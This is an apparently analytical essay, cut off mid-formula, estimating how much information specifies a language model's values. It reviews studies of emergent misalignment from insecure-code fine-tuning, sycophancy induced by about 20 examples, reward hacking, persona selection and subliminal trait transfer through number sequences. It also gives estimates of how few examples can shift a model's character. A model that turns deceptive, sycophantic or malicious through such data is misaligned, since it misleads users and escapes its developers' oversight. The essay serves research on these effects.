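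The essay proposes an experiment to test whether human values are low-dimensional. Researchers would ask people to compare pairs of options and see when further answers stopped improving predictions. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should level off after roughly 150 comparisons. This result would give the number of dimensions, but not the number of bits needed to define them.

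### Simple rewards and rich experience

Even if evolution gave people a simple reward system, their values could still be complex. A commenter on the essay compares the brain with an AI that learns complicated values from complicated training data, although the rule for scoring its performance is simple. A few lines of code can express the objective in pretraining a language model, for instance, but the trained weights fill many gigabytes because they also depend on the text. For a human being, the corresponding bound is:

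K(adult values) ≤ K(inherited reward and learning system) + K(experience) + a constant

The experience term could easily be as large as the genome. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 420 million waking seconds in 20 years. Recording those years at just ten bits per second would take about 525 megabytes. This is an upper bound, since most of what happens to people probably doesn't affect their values. But the total could still be large even if the reward system is small.

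The same commenter doubts that human values are especially simple, but thinks they can't take up all the brain's spare capacity. Any effective learner needs a preference for simple solutions, whether or not its instructions came through a genome. That preference might make learned values more compressible than the experiences that produced them, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

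Abbeel and Ng's program is designed to match the expert, so it can end up copying the expert's mistakes. An AI meant to help people get what they want would have to separate their mistakes from their aims. As the previous section noted, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations.

They assume that the AI already knows a person's policy π, which is a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. The AI has to find a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π. Three artificial explanations always fit:

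- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always chooses the highest reward.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always chooses the lowest reward.

In a short talk on the result, Armstrong sums up one of these simple theories as "humans are fully rational," meaning that every decision anyone has ever made was the best possible one.

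Each of these explanations consists of π and a few lines of code, so none is much longer than π. No explanation can be much shorter than π, because applying its planner to its reward produces π. The artificial explanations are therefore always among the simplest, and a preference for simplicity gives the AI no strong reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if running time counts towards complexity. Choosing the wrong explanation could lead to a large loss. If the AI assumes nothing about how rational the person is, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

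Their further claim, that a reasonable explanation is considerably longer than the artificial ones, is a conjecture. It rests partly on how much detail about human error a reasonable explanation would need. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to include the size of this error for each person and each product, while in the artificial ones the size is the same everywhere.

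This doesn't prove that the reasonable explanation is longer. If the brain works by pursuing goals with an imperfect planner, the shortest program for π might contain that planner and those goals, and the artificial explanations would then have to contain them too. However, an explanation with both the planner and the goals reversed would still be only slightly longer, and a different programming language could make it the shorter one.

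The AI therefore needs information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "normative assumptions", which cover which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Choosing between a reward function and its opposite takes only one bit. Ruling out the three artificial explanations by name takes a few more, but others remain, such as using one of the three in some situations and another in the rest. People disagree about the remaining choices, such as which actions are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

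Some of the missing information might come from inside the brain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Inspecting her reasoning could show whether it depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but only to someone who knew which parts of her brain represented each.

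Asking Alice about her aims doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and π already includes it. To learn from the answer, an AI must assume that people's statements about their own aims are usually honest and well informed. That assumption takes one sentence in English, and a language model could interpret it using what it has learned about honesty and self-knowledge. A programmer starting from nothing would have to define both. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from enough data, but nobody knows how small that set could be.

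## How short a program turns a pretrained model into a capable assistant?

The estimates for human values are rough, but researchers have measured how much information it takes to turn a pretrained model into a useful one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of about 500 bytes greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics or translation. Their best instruction-following performance took slightly more than 1.25 megabytes. These figures are upper bounds on C given the model, the quantity defined in the first section.

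### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The experiments test the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023). Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *LIMA* used 1,000 varied prompts with replies in one consistent, helpful style, and the resulting model followed instructions well.

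Other researchers supported the hypothesis by training very few parameters, or by writing a good prompt without any training. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a little training, and found that it often keeps improving. The two sides could disagree because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. They propose that many tasks would take a long program from scratch but only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. They found no principled cut-off for "short" or for a good enough score, so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

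### Three ways to build the program

One kind of program contains training examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering the test questions. The researchers tried sets of 8 to 32,768 examples, and also all the data they had. A second kind contains the weights of a trained adapter and attaches the adapter to the model. The third kind contains a prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and puts it before every question.

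Examples and prompts would take up a lot of space as ordinary text, so the researchers use the model itself to compress them, using arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. It keeps the share of the token that actually comes first, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. Any number in the final interval identifies the whole text, because a decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions.

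The width of the final interval is the product of the tokens' probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The number of bits needed to pick out a number inside it is therefore about

log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + …

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide, which takes about six bits to specify. When a program contains training data, the model trains on each batch before decoding the next, as Alice's and Bob's copies did in the first section, so later batches tend to take fewer bits.

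Each adapter weight adds 16 bits to a program's length, except in a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, which learns the precision and rank each matrix needs. To save time, the researchers calculated the compressed sizes from the model's probabilities instead of running the encoder. Software libraries don't count toward the length, so someone could hide an entire solution in one, but the most specialised library in these experiments only does arithmetic coding with language models.

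### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. They used three tasks:

- GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, scored by whether the final answer is right.
- FLORES-200 tests translation, here from English to French. Its BLEU score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the output matches a human translation.
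- IFEval combines requests with rules that a script can check, such as "do not use commas".

Without any adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 on translation.

| Task and model | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 32B | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
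| Translation, Olmo 3 7B | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Instruction following, all three models | Slightly over 10^7 bits (1.25 megabytes) | Each model's best |
| Mathematics, SmolLM3 | About 5 × 10^10 bits (6.2 gigabytes) | The model's best, 58.4% |

Most of the shortest programs use prompts, and their scripts alone take 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is one of these, only about 650 bits (82 bytes) are left for the compressed prompt. Training data gives the best scores at medium lengths, and adapters give the best scores at the longest lengths.

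Returns from longer programs diminish quickly. For Olmo 3 32B, a program 275 times longer raises the mathematics score by only six percentage points, and the largest programs barely improve on that.

SmolLM3's unusually large figure, 6.2 gigabytes, is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so it appears to come from storing a complete fine-tuned model. The true minimum is probably far smaller. The mathematics training set compresses to about 3 × 10^7 bits, or 4 megabytes, and a program that unpacked this data and repeated the training run exactly would produce the same weights.

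### What pretraining and post-training contribute

To separate the effects of each stage of training, the researchers also ran the experiments on networks with random weights and on fully post-trained models. The best mathematics score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. For instruction following, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network probably scored as high as 26.6% because gibberish can satisfy some instructions, such as a rule against commas.

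Post-training again raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. The program length needed to reach the best scores fell by a much larger factor. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million bits to reach its best instruction-following score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10^4 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores.

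Post-training put the missing information into the weights, which don't count toward the program's length. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data, or about 150 gigabytes. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the drop in program length. The length of a program for a post-trained model therefore measures how much the user still has to add and excludes what the developers added earlier.

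### Three earlier results in the same unit

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx argued against the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They found that on many tasks a model keeps improving as it trains on more examples, so a few examples can't be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that this depends on the target score, because a short program can reach a high score while the last few points take far more information.

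In *BitDelta* (2024), Liu and colleagues compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter, with little loss of performance. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3's three billion parameters, one bit each comes to 375 megabytes, about 100 times the compressed size of the whole mathematics training set, so even compressed weight changes are a wasteful way to describe what fine-tuning did.

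*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after only its output layer was trained. Mathematical reasoning was not superficial by that test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what changing the output layer can elicit. When they tried the same method on Olmo 3 7B, the programs were neither short nor accurate.

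They also tried to shorten their programs by storing a few batches of data and a few numbers that set how strongly each batch changes each layer. This didn't beat the simpler methods. They can't tell whether the programs are already close to the shortest possible or whether this was the wrong idea.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a model's mathematics with an even smaller change. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes each weight matrix W and finds the few directions in which it acts most strongly. It then changes the matrix to

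W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W itself and describe those strongest directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices can share the same coefficients, so a few numbers can alter the whole network.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already been through post-training, solved 76% of GSM8K problems. After reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters, it solved 91%, and with 120 parameters it solved 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes.

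Supervised training on written solutions did much worse than reinforcement learning, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives only a mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K runs made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so the 90,000 marks contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports a similar argument for why adapters of minimal rank can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

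The 26 bytes (208 bits) leave out the code that finds the directions, regenerates the random matrices and applies the change, so they are not a program length as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it. Their scripts take thousands of bits, so a complete program would consist mostly of code.

### Why a tiny update doesn't make the skill simple

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, and that the 26-byte update may only change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. That would be less surprising than so small an update teaching the model arithmetic.

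The paper's figures fit this explanation. A second set of experiments used a different training set-up and took its starting score from earlier work. In these experiments, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raises the score to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore reflect how the researchers prompted and tested the model.

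Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer example in *How Low Can You Go*. They tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the post-training that produced the Instruct version. When the model chose each token at random according to its own probabilities, it solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems. Changing one setting so that it always chose the most probable token raised this to 88.0%, with no further training.

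Other models respond much less to tiny updates. Kulkarni and colleagues applied their own version of TinyLoRA to ten models. Training up to four parameters changed the scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek by at most 1.9 points on the study's two main tests. An ordinary rank-32 adapter improved Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so these models could learn to do better, but not through a few random directions. Morris and colleagues also found Llama less responsive than Qwen, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

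Even for Qwen, training more than a few parameters can bring larger gains. On MATH-500, a harder test, Kulkarni and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the base model by 6.9 points with four parameters, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with 81 million. These scores are for random sampling, so part of each gain may again come from making the model choose its most probable tokens more often.

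Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes both positions and proves a limit on learning from feedback that marks answers right or wrong. In the worst case, any method may need exponentially many of these marks to improve much on the pretrained model. When a model almost never produces a correct answer, training has very little to reinforce.

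Moving Qwen from one score to the other required changing at most 26 bytes of parameters. A program that solves the same problems without Qwen or any other model could be enormous.

### What a matching measurement for values would need

These experiments cover mathematics, translation and instruction following. None tests whether a model is honest, or what it does when helping one person would harm another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their method could measure how much easier a released model makes some unsafe task, but they didn't try it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a curve of program length against a score for values.

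The closest result is from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They asked an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 5, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could do this only by creating training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and scored each with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65%, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

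Chen and colleagues count the 2,400 examples in their set but don't measure its size in bits. At 200 tokens per example and one bit per token, the set would come to 60 kilobytes. The actual figure might be much lower, because the examples came from simple templates and public data sets. But any estimate based on these examples leaves out the training on alignment-relevant data that the early version had already received. To measure how much information values require beyond pretraining, researchers would have to start from a model that has had no such training.

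They would also need a test that scores what a model does. *ANIMASK* (2026) had language models play characters in simulated stories and compared their decisions with those of the same models without the persona. Characters often acted as their personas required, but largely because the model would have made the same choice anyway. How well a character expressed its traits in interviews barely predicted how much the persona changed its decisions. A test of values should therefore include many situations in which the desired values and the model's default lead to different choices.

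Chen and colleagues use a score that takes the starting point into account:

share of the gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that goes from 80% to 90% has closed half the gap to 100%. Measuring the share of the gap closed, rather than the final score, avoids crediting an empty program with values the model already had.

Some of the materials for such a test already exist. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains models on only 900 examples, then scores them on 240 harmful requests and 360 questions about persona. Researchers who want to specify a particular person's values could build on *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), which measures how much a written profile helps a model predict someone's judgements. A language model wrote the profiles from examples of people's judgements, and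 the profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in those examples.

The answer could depend heavily on the threshold. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play 15 historical figures. With only a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), the model adopted the character's identity in 100% of cases but scored 59 out of 100 for expressing the character's worldview. Fine-tuned models adopted the identity in 98.4% of cases and scored 86.8 for worldview. A prompt is therefore enough if the model only has to give the right name, but these prompts fail if it has to score 80 for worldview.

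For values, an average score isn't enough either. A model could behave well in 99.9% of situations and do something disastrous in the rest, which is the kind of error that worries people who think values are fragile. The test would need a separate limit on serious failures, and a low limit takes many trials to check. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations, researchers would have to test it in about 30,000 randomly chosen situations and see no failures.

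With a test and a threshold in place, researchers could build programs from prompts, training data and adapters, from a few hundred bytes up to many megabytes, and plot the best score at each length. They should do this for at least two sets of values, such as the familiar character of a helpful, honest adviser and an invented moral code that has equally detailed rules but appears nowhere in the training text. If the adviser took a few hundred bytes and the invented code took far more, that would be good evidence that the short program selects something the model learned in pretraining. If both took about the same, familiarity would explain little of why the adviser's program can be so short.

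## How few examples shift a model's whole character?

Eighty short texts were enough to change how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects. In OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), researchers chose eight subjects, including violence, health, injustice and terrorism, and set out a position on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 question-and-answer texts that followed these positions, each between 40 and 340 words long.

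The researchers also trained control models on a data set of similar size and style, to check that the content of the 80 texts mattered. For each model size, people rated 120 outputs from 1 to 5 for how well each matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 texts came closest, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

The texts took up about 120 kilobytes, or 0.00002% of the 570 gigabytes on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3. They contain roughly 27,000 tokens, which would compress to about 7 kilobytes at two bits per token. That is an upper bound on the information needed to meet a fairly low standard of fidelity. The test had only 40 prompts, all on the eight chosen subjects, and the researchers used test results to revise the texts.

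### Insecure code

Researchers later tested models on subjects far from their training. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. A typical flaw lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The examples didn't mention the flaws or state any harmful intent.

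The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and in another a user said she had had enough of her husband. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists praise for Nazis, factual lies and dangerous medical advice among the results. A separate language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored at least 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

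Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, give the rates that Betley and colleagues reported:

| Model trained on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | about 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 4.7% |

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and got 6.6%, consistent with the original figure. They also found that the rate can depend on whether training uses a low-rank adapter or changes all the weights. The new behaviour covers many subjects, but most answers from GPT-4o and Qwen were still acceptable, so "a changed character" here means a changed mixture of answers.

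### Smaller training sets

A model's character can shift with far fewer than the 6,000 examples Betley and colleagues used. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used about 20 examples to make models sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. In each training example, a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. In the test, the user proposes a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model confirms that too. At one bit per token, twenty examples of 100 tokens each would take 250 bytes.

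Africa and Mani excluded runs in which training failed to produce the behaviour, so their result shows that 20 examples can be enough, but not how often they are. They also tested only on the same kind of arithmetic problem, so the result is weak evidence of a change in character. To produce emergent misalignment, they used 3,000 examples of risky financial advice.

Few experiments vary the number of examples while keeping everything else the same. Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000, 2,000 or 500 different insecure-code examples, with the same number of training steps for each set. The models trained on 500 were less misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 data sets reported to cause emergent misalignment. It tests only sets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to come from a shortage of data.

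The number of examples is also a poor guide to their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed a fifth of the harmful examples from a training set, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10, depending on which examples were removed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the format of the prompts, which made the training more or less effective.

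The the share of bad examples needed to cause emergent misalignment also depends on their subject. Drake and Eberstadt report that in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026), about 75% of the examples had to be bad when they were code, but only about 25% when they were health advice.

Wang reports that a few hundred harmless examples can reverse the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found an even faster recovery, after a small number of good examples, but concludes that superficial features of the training texts can strongly influence such results.

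### Characters as hypotheses

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model offers an explanation of why narrow examples have broad effects. In the formal version, Marks and colleagues treat each character that the Assistant might have as a hypothesis. Pretraining gives every hypothesis a probability. Post-training on a request x with a reply y then raises the probability of characters who would give that reply and lowers the probability of characters who wouldn't. This is Bayes' rule:

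P(character, given the examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples, given the character)

Someone who quietly puts security flaws into code is unlikely to be a competent, honest assistant, and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and those characters would also give different advice about husbands. *Thousand-dimensional structure*, an essay from the AI research organisation Resolution, traces the link to the pretraining text. People who write malicious code may be malicious in other ways, and a network that has learned this correlation predicts text better.

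The same reasoning applies to changes unrelated to good and evil. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training on archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and gave the number of American states as 38.

If examples work as evidence about a character, their effect should depend on the context of each reply. Researchers test this with a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they keep the insecure code but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for it. The flawed code is then a sign of obedience, so the broad misalignment should disappear. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, this change reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

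The starting model also helps determine the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. We would expect this if the examples reweight possibilities the model already learned in pretraining, though other accounts of fine-tuning could also fit the finding.

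Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how completely it explains that behavior. They note that developers are making post-training longer and more intensive, which could make future models less like characters from the pretraining text.

### Twenty bits from ten examples

The persona selection model makes it possible to estimate how many examples a change of character needs. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the probability of a character with the probability of all the alternatives together:

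new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of example 1 × likelihood ratio of example 2 × …

An example's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the example is if the Assistant has this character than if it doesn't. We multiply the ratios to combine evidence from several examples, or take their base-2 logarithms and add the evidence in bits.

Suppose a character starts with odds of one to a million. Making the odds even takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits of evidence. An example that is four times as likely under this character as under the alternatives supplies log₂(4), or two bits, so ten such examples are enough.

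| Examples | Evidence | Probability of the character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 8 | 16 bits | 6% |
| 10 | 20 bits | 51% |
| 12 | 24 bits | 94% |
| 15 | 30 bits | 99.9% |

Almost all of the visible change happens between the eighth and twelfth examples, so someone who tested the model after five would probably notice no change.

The examples themselves contain far more than these 20 bits. Ten replies of 200 tokens each would come to 2,000 bits at one bit per token, but most of those bits specify wording and subject matter that have no bearing on character. Like a catalogue number in a library of a million books, the 20 bits are useful only to a receiver that already has what they refer to.

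### What the calculation assumes

The ten examples must be independent, meaning that each adds evidence the others don't. Ten copies of one example supply only two bits in total, and ten examples written from one template may supply little more.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence accumulates from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would make a certain statement, each followed by a particular persona's answer. The five personas included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then suddenly, as the table shows.

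However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues modelled it as proportional to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α (alpha) is a constant fitted to the data. Their model's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. If α is 0.5 and the first example supplies two bits, for example, then N examples supply 2√N bits, and reaching 20 bits takes 100 examples instead of ten.

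The calculation also groups all the alternatives together, although some may explain the examples just as well as malice does. A careless programmer also writes insecure code. If a careless programmer is a thousand times more probable than a malicious one at the start, and both would write the same code, that ratio stays the same however many examples there are. Only evidence that is more likely under one than the other can change it. Six thousand flawed programs without one safe answer might do so, because even careless people sometimes write safe code.

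Another rival character behaves badly only in situations that resemble the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* studied three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Models that seem well behaved after these remedies can still give misaligned answers when questions contain cues from the original training. A model that recovers quickly on the standard questions may therefore still retain part of the change.

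The strength of a harmful example as evidence about the Assistant also depends on who appears to be speaking. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, but that earlier experiments put the harmful answers in a repeated pattern that ended with a space for the model's own reply. The same text in a retrieved document is someone else's claim, so it is weaker evidence about the Assistant.

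Finally, fine-tuning only resembles Bayesian updating. An ideal Bayesian learns nothing from rereading an example, but Africa and Mani trained on their 20 examples ten times. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, also affects the size of the update. No amount of evidence can select a character to which the pretrained model assigns zero probability.

These complications may explain why experiments use thousands of examples when the calculation suggests ten would be enough. If GPT-4o's malicious character also started with odds of one to a million, and we treat the 20% rate of misaligned answers as its final probability, then its odds rose to one to four. That takes about 18 bits, or 0.003 bits for each of the 6,000 examples. This figure is only illustrative because nobody has measured the starting odds, but even odds of one to a billion would give less than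 0.005 bits per example.

### How behaviour in one subject predicts another

If training examples change the probability of a single character, a model's behaviour should change across different subjects together. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. In parallel experiments, they trained models to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions.

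They compared the rates on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line:

probit(rate in the new subject) ≈ a + b × probit(rate in the training subject)

The slope b measures how strongly the behaviour spreads, and a is a constant. For medical advice and home repairs, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models. Each of the other pairs had its own line, which was also largely the same across models.

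Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than always guessing the fifth model's average.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the rank of the adapter mostly made unsafe medical advice and unsafe advice about home repairs rise or fall together, so weaker training generally reduced both. Changing the number of examples had a similar effect, although the researchers tried only 2,048 to 6,144, on one model.

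Training only a few layers could change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained just the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained just the last three. If both rates started at 50% and training raised the medical rate to 98%, the rate for home repairs would rise to about 90% with the steeper slope and 77% with the flatter one. Training just the last three layers gave a flatter slope in all ten pairs of subjects.

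Sycophancy didn't follow this pattern. It was about as common in the new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice.

A shared line means the rate in one subject largely determines the rate in another, so a training set doesn't have to specify each separately. But the line doesn't prove there is an underlying character. Earlier research found similar lines for classification accuracy, and Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same effect of layer depth when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages.

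The rates depend heavily on the scoring rule. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers in two ways, classing 25.4% as unsafe under their own instructions but only 4.3% as misaligned under Betley and colleagues' rules. The straight lines appeared under both, so the relationship between subjects is more dependable than any single percentage.

### The default persona

Behaviour that a model learns under one system prompt, such as one describing a playful character, can also spread to other prompts, but it doesn't always. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, which it shows when there is no system prompt and which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. If so, training that changes the default persona should have broad effects, while training under a prompt that evokes a persona very different from the default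 should have narrow ones.

In a small motivating experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, although the original model accepted none.

For the main test, they trained 120 models, covering every combination of two starting models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They defined narrowness as

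narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Before training, they also measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default by comparing the model's average activations under that prompt and the default prompt. Training tended to have narrower effects when the distance was greater. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 no linear relationship.

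To test whether distance from the default has a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the behaviours under the playful prompt. Sycophancy and reward hacking spread much more widely than before, with the narrowness of sycophancy falling from 26 percentage points to 5.6 and that of reward hacking from 18.5 to about zero. Goblin mentions stayed fairly narrow, at 51.3 points compared with 61.9 before, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

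In Bayesian terms, a reply under the default persona is evidence about the Assistant in general, but a reply under an unusual prompt may be evidence only about how the Assistant behaves with that prompt. Two training sets with identical replies but different prompts can therefore change a model's character by very different amounts.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from examples that don't appear to contain it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference, then had it generate seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data acquired the preference. The transfer occurs between a teacher and student that started from the same model.

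A plausible explanation is that the preference slightly changes what the teacher writes on every subject, including numbers. A student with nearly the same weights can match those small differences most easily by changing in the same way as the teacher, which also gives it the preference. In a model with different weights, matching the same numbers may require changes unrelated to the preference.

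Resolution groups subliminal learning with emergent misalignment and attributes both to traits that occur together in the pretraining text. That account has difficulty explaining why subliminal learning requires the two models to share an origin. Unrelated models trained on much the same text should learn much the same correlations, so a trait should pass between them too. The relevant associations seem to lie at least partly in the details of a particular model's weights.

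Subliminal learning isn't always easy to reproduce. Africa and Mani tried a version with 50 training examples on five models, running it five times on each, and fewer than a fifth of the runs produced a measurable preference. They dropped subliminal learning from their main experiments.

When the transfer does work, a list of numbers can be a short description of a preference, but only for a student that shares the teacher's origin, because the information needed to interpret the numbers is in the student's weights.

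## How small a change to the weights alters a model's values?

Rank-one adapters of a few megabytes or less can make a 14-billion-parameter model refuse harmful requests, and an adapter of about 38 kilobytes can produce emergent misalignment. But a smaller change to the weights can alter a model's character more than a larger one. In one set of experiments on insecure code, the lowest-rank adapters changed the model's character the most, and retraining all the weights hardly changed it.

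### Counting the numbers in an adapter

A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

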